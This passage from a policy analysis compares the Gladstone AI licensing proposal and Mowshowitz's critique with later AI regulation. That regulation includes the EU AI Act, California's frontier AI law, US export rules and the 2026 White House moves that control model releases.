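Lawmakers have since adopted thresholds close to several of these numbers, but with much lighter duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and imposes duties at that level. Gladstone's example would have banned training above the same threshold.

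A developer above that threshold has to test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A guide by the law firm BCLP, *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, says the developer must also tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has "high impact capabilities" or foreseeably might have them. It does not need the Commission's permission to train. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than the threshold implies. The Commission can apply the duties to a model below the threshold, and can change the threshold itself. The Commission's guidelines use a lower figure, 10^23, as a sign that a model counts as general-purpose, and the example's Tier 2 begins at that figure.

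California set its threshold at 10^26 operations, the figure Mowshowitz considered the more likely starting point for Tier 3. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, counts compute used in later fine-tuning as well as in the original training run. Developers of models above the threshold must publish a report when they release one and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. California, too, does not require a licence or forbid any training run.

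A model trained with less compute than that threshold is not a frontier model under the California law, however capable it is. A developer that has trained at least one model above the threshold keeps its duties as a company, but it doesn't have to publish release reports for its models below it. While California was still working out its approach, LawAI, a legal research institute, warned that efficiency gains could make thresholds based on training compute obsolete. The law provides for a yearly review of its definitions, starting in 2027.

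An American export rule of January 2025 restricted sending the weights of powerful closed models abroad. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), no existing model met the rule's threshold, which would rise automatically as open models improved. This applies Mowshowitz's argument about GPT-3.5, that there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download a better one. The argument about algorithms pushes in the opposite direction, because if the same abilities take less compute each year, a limit meant to stop dangerous training has to fall. Gladstone's Tier 3 was supposed to use one number both to stop dangerous training and to protect secrets, although the second purpose requires the limit to rise. President Trump rescinded the export rule before it was properly tested, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington research organisation.

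### Other ways to decide who needs a licence

Most specialists now treat compute as a first filter. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal and technical overview, supports using it to identify models that may be risky and deserve closer examination. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, which is a real advantage over tests that need a model to exist. In an Oxford survey of experts, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), participants generally wanted several types of threshold, each with its own purpose. One might trigger scrutiny and another might halt development, and they could be based on a model's abilities, its training compute or the likely harm. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) still fixes duties in advance for each tier but defines the tiers by expected harm, which is closer to what regulators care about, though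 much harder to measure.

Another option is to regulate large AI developers instead of particular models or uses, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. The law would then cover a big lab however efficiently it trained its models. It might miss a small firm with an unusually good method, so this works best while the dangerous models come from a few rich companies. Mowshowitz expected most of the danger in the following years to come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or from someone who stole their models, so the approach fits his view of the risk better than his own thresholds do.

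In 2026 the United States had something like licensing, without any thresholds. The White House intervened over the release of Anthropic's model Mythos, although it had no specific authority to block releases and no set standard for doing so. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, calling the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that in June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the government had cleared, after the administration requested it.

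These interventions came after training, when officials could examine a finished model's abilities. FAISA would have acted earlier, under published rules. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) now tests models and has published evaluations of several Chinese systems. But the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* found no public record of how agencies use CAISI's findings in their decisions.

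## Open weights, penalties and a treaty, and whether they could be adopted

A licensing system does little good if a developer can publish a dangerous model for anyone to download, ignore an order to stop, or move abroad. The Gladstone plan therefore adds a ban on publishing powerful models, civil and criminal penalties, emergency powers and a treaty. Mowshowitz accepted most of these in some form, but he could not see how the United States would get China to sign the treaty.

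### Publishing model weights

The plan asks the authorities to consider banning the publication of model weights, so that powerful models stay under their developers' control. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Once the weights are public, users can remove the safeguards easily and cheaply, which according to Time is what persuaded the authors. Safety tests on a closed model are therefore weak evidence about what people could do with an open one. The plan argues that there is little hope of fixing the problem afterwards, because controls on how people share or use open models don't work, and the victims of an attack might have no way to hold the original developer liable.

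Edouard Harris regretted the proposed ban. He told Time that open source was "overall massively positive for the world" and that the team had spent a long time looking for alternatives. He kept the ban because a model that looks safe on release could turn out to be dangerous years later, when nobody can recall it.

Mowshowitz presumed that developers could publish Tier 1 models but not Tier 3 models, which left the question of where in Tier 2 to draw the line. His higher thresholds would put that line well above Gladstone's, since he did not much mind the idea of publishing GPT-3.5. He also pointed out that if a clearly stronger model is already open, that is fairly good evidence that a weaker one is safe to publish. This is sensible, but a rule based on it would let the least cautious developer in the world set the limit for everyone else.

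*Beyond the Binary*, a 2026 report, also proposes a graded system, in which how open a model may be depends on its demonstrated safety and the circumstances of its release. These criteria are closer to the actual danger than training compute is. But Harris's worry applies here too, because a developer can only demonstrate safety against the attack methods known at the time.

Greg Allen, the Washington analyst, sympathised with the view that open models make the risks harder for policymakers to manage. But he objected that American law has limited reach, and asked whether the open-source community would just move to Europe. China soon became the bigger problem. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) describes Chinese open models such as Qwen and DeepSeek as the bedrock of academic research and industrial use in many countries. An American ban would not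 cover these models. It would still prevent the open release of the strongest American models, which would be useful as long as they are well ahead of foreign open models.

The ban would also have drawbacks. Ben Brooks, who had criticised the plan's tiers, argued in 2025 for open frontier models, and there is a good case for them. Researchers can study and alter an open model without a company's permission. Countries that don't want to depend on an American supplier can run one themselves, which Chatham House sees as part of the Chinese models' appeal. If only a few companies may hold the best models, those companies also gain a great deal of power, which should bother anyone who worries about regulatory capture.

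These benefits easily justify publishing models that can't do catastrophic harm, but they are a much weaker reason to publish a model that could help someone kill thousands of people. So the disagreement is largely about how soon such models will arrive and whether anyone can recognise one before its developer publishes it.

### Liability, prison and emergency powers

Under the plan, developers would owe the public a duty of care, which would require them to prevent accidental harm, stop their systems from breaking into other people's computers, and keep the weights secure. Mowshowitz read this as strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even if they were careful. He also read it as a ban on open weights, since nobody can publish weights and keep them secure. He agreed that developers impose risks on outsiders without paying for them and that the law needs some answer to this.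 But he did not think existing models were so capable that it would be irresponsible to let malicious people have them.

A cautious company that isn't sure how dangerous its model is might enter Tier 3 to limit its liability. This option doesn't help a developer who wants to publish weights, because Tier 3 presumably forbids publishing them. The careless developers who most need supervision are also the least likely to volunteer.

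Liability also stops deterring a company once the possible damage exceeds everything the company owns. A start-up worth $1 billion loses no more by causing $200 billion in damage than by causing $1 billion. Mowshowitz noticed that the plan doesn't mention compulsory insurance, an idea he associates with the economist Robin Hanson. An insurer would have to judge the risk beforehand and charge for it, which would give even a small developer a reason to be careful. But insurance can't compensate anyone for extinction, so there is still a case for rules that apply before the harm.

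The plan proposes criminal penalties for the worst violations. Mowshowitz thought it very reasonable, given the stakes, to make wilfully ignoring a direct order to stop a felony. He wanted to narrow the offence of breaching "the conditions", which sounded vague to him, and he thought the proposals as a whole needed cutting back and careful drafting. He was right to treat the two offences differently, because a developer who has received an order knows what it forbids, while an engineer could break a vague condition without realising it.

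The emergency powers would let officials suspend a licence, make a developer switch off particular abilities or take precautions, and in extreme cases halt the whole industry. Developers could sue for their economic losses if the action later proved unjustified. Mowshowitz said emergency powers should always make people nervous, and he hated how the plan framed them, but he still wanted the government to be able to make a company stand down while everyone worked out what was happening. The right to sue is a good safeguard against abuse, but it could discourage officials from acting on uncertain evidence, which may be all they have in a fast-moving emergency.

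Mowshowitz was less willing to accept limits on publishing research that makes AI more efficient. One of the plan's concerns is direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simple method of training a model on people's preferences between answers. Developers use DPO to make models behave as people want, so a rule broad enough to cover it would also restrict some work on safety. Researchers in other countries could keep publishing regardless.

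### The treaty and China

Ideally, the plan would end in a treaty that applies its licensing rules everywhere. The International AI Agency would carry out inspections, cloud providers would have reporting duties, and hardware would help to track the chips. In a passage that Time quotes, Gladstone AI writes that controlling the spread of AI chips might be the "most important requirement" for long-term safety. It suggests granting export licences only for chips with built-in technology that can show whether someone is using them in a large training run. It also warns that too much regulation could strengthen foreign chipmakers and cause the United States to lose its influence over the supply chain.

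Mowshowitz thought this was the right goal if the thresholds were right. He also thought it was wise not to demand even closer monitoring, which would push other countries to build their own supply chains. He expected less from the steps leading up to the treaty, in which American diplomats would brief heads of state and the ambassador to the United Nations would start setting up an intergovernmental commission on frontier AI. He had no objection, but a UN group was already meeting and he did not see what another would add.

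His main complaint was that the plan amounted to "AI for me (and my friends) but not for thee". China would need a reason to sign the agreement, and Mowshowitz found no discussion of what it might need. If China stayed out, the United States would have to either keep so far ahead that China's choices didn't matter or cut off its supply of chips. A strict limit on training would make it harder to stay ahead, because American labs would have to stop at the limit and Chinese labs could catch up by reaching it. Cutting off the chips would work only if China could not make decent ones itself, which he thought would be hard to ensure.

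The Gladstone plan cites the history of nuclear weapons as a hopeful precedent, but that history supports Mowshowitz's complaint. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised access to civilian nuclear technology to countries that gave up the bomb. The Gladstone supply-chain regime would withhold technology, and Mowshowitz found that the plan offered nothing comparable in return.

Harris and colleagues partly answer this by putting building a consensus on catastrophic risk first among their diplomatic actions. A Chinese government that feared losing control of its own AI would have a selfish reason to sign a treaty. But it would still have to trust the United States not to cheat, and the plan lists reliable verification as an unsolved problem.

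Later proposals try to fill this gap. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes two main approaches, both of which appear in a recent essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. One is to slow China down with chip controls, tighter security at American labs and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a rival's outputs. The other is to make a deal, which in Amodei's version would ban certain dangerous uses of AI, such as designing biological weapons. The article's subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, suggests combining them, with the United States easing its restrictions if China agreed to slow down. That would give China something to gain, though each side would still need a way to check that the other was complying.

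### Two forecasts about Washington

Time sent Allen a summary of the proposed ban on large training runs, and he said the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt it. American policy at the time was to require more transparency from developers above a compute threshold, and Allen did not expect that to change without "some kind of exogenous shock". Mowshowitz replied that a year or two earlier Allen would probably have said the same about a reporting threshold, but that at least one shock had since come and the government had adopted such a threshold. He expected more shocks to follow.

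Mark Beall, the report's third author, launched a super PAC called Americans for AI Safety on the day Gladstone published the report. It aimed to raise millions of dollars, make AI safety a key issue in the 2024 elections and get a law passed by the end of that year. Congress passed no such law. Time cited a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 77% of voters thought the government should do more to regulate AI, but many voters who tell a pollster they want regulation don't choose a candidate because of it.

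On 20 January 2025 President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts. Biden had signed it less than fifteen months earlier. Mowshowitz had cited the order's reporting threshold as a precedent against Allen, so even if a shock produces a rule, that rule may not survive the next election. Allen did not foresee this either, since he had expected the government to keep its approach.

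The White House's July 2025 action plan took almost the opposite position to Gladstone's on open weights. It aimed to give America "leading open models founded on American values", as Chatham House quotes it, presumably so that other countries would choose them over Chinese ones.

### The voluntary framework of 2026

The next shock was Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking abilities became public in April 2026. Trump postponed an executive order on AI oversight in May, then signed one less than two weeks later, on 2 June (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (Axios, 2026) described it as a narrowed order that did not compel companies to share information about their latest models.

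Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), officials would develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

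The administration presents this as cooperation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contrasts its record with Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies". JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports that Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman, thought the order was too weak because companies could still release powerful models without any meaningful evaluation.

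Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, which ended public access to both. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on a limited basis, and in July the government approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because every developer has now seen what can happen to a company that displeases the government.

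The Center is a progressive think tank and a harsh critic of Trump, but its argument does not depend on its politics. OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request, and Ball, the former Trump adviser, agrees with the Center. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases" on unspecified criteria. Beyer's complaint can also be true. The order does not require anyone to submit a model, but the government can use other laws against a company that does not cooperate.

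Allen has so far been right about the ban on training, which the United States still does not have. Mowshowitz was right that more shocks would come and change what the government was willing to do. His forecast was easier to get right, because he gave no date and did not say what the shocks would lead to. Neither foresaw that an administration hostile to regulation would start controlling releases without a new law.

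The current system resembles Gladstone's proposal mainly in that companies wait for the government's permission. FAISA would have had its powers from Congress, and a developer that lost money through an unjustified emergency order could have sued. Congress has not explicitly authorized the current system, and the government finished its framework in August without publishing it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework was still secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, reported the same on 13 October and added that it was unclear which models the framework covered. Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center's article, warns there that a president could hold back one company's model while allowing the release of a model from a rival in which the president's family had invested. This case is hypothetical, but secret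 rules would make it hard for outsiders to tell if it had happened.

The June order is also narrower in scope than Gladstone's plan, which aimed to guard against weaponization and loss of control. The order selects models only by their cyber abilities. Mowshowitz wrote in his review that many national security officials can only imagine specific, concrete threats, often from a foreign enemy, but he thought such threats were enough to justify many of the right measures. The order partly supports his view, since a hacking threat did lead the government to examine models before release. But a test of hacking ability could easily miss a model that is dangerous for another reason.

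Some proposals now before Congress are closer to what Gladstone proposed. The FRONTIER Act, described in *Congress moves at tech pace*, includes independent audits, incident reporting and an emergency authority, and would override some state laws. The Center for American Progress wants any power to restrict a model to be temporary, with public disclosure and court review. Anthropic has proposed government testing modelled on aviation safety, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, so at least one frontier lab is asking for a fairly strong regulator.

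The White House has continued to prefer agreements with companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, and technology leaders signed a separate accord (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Six companies joined the accord, which contains voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Mowshowitz had responded "Good luck with that" to Gladstone's fallback of a voluntary pause, but he thought the labs might voluntarily adopt safety policies like the ones Anthropic and OpenAI already had. The accord is much closer to those policies than to a pause.
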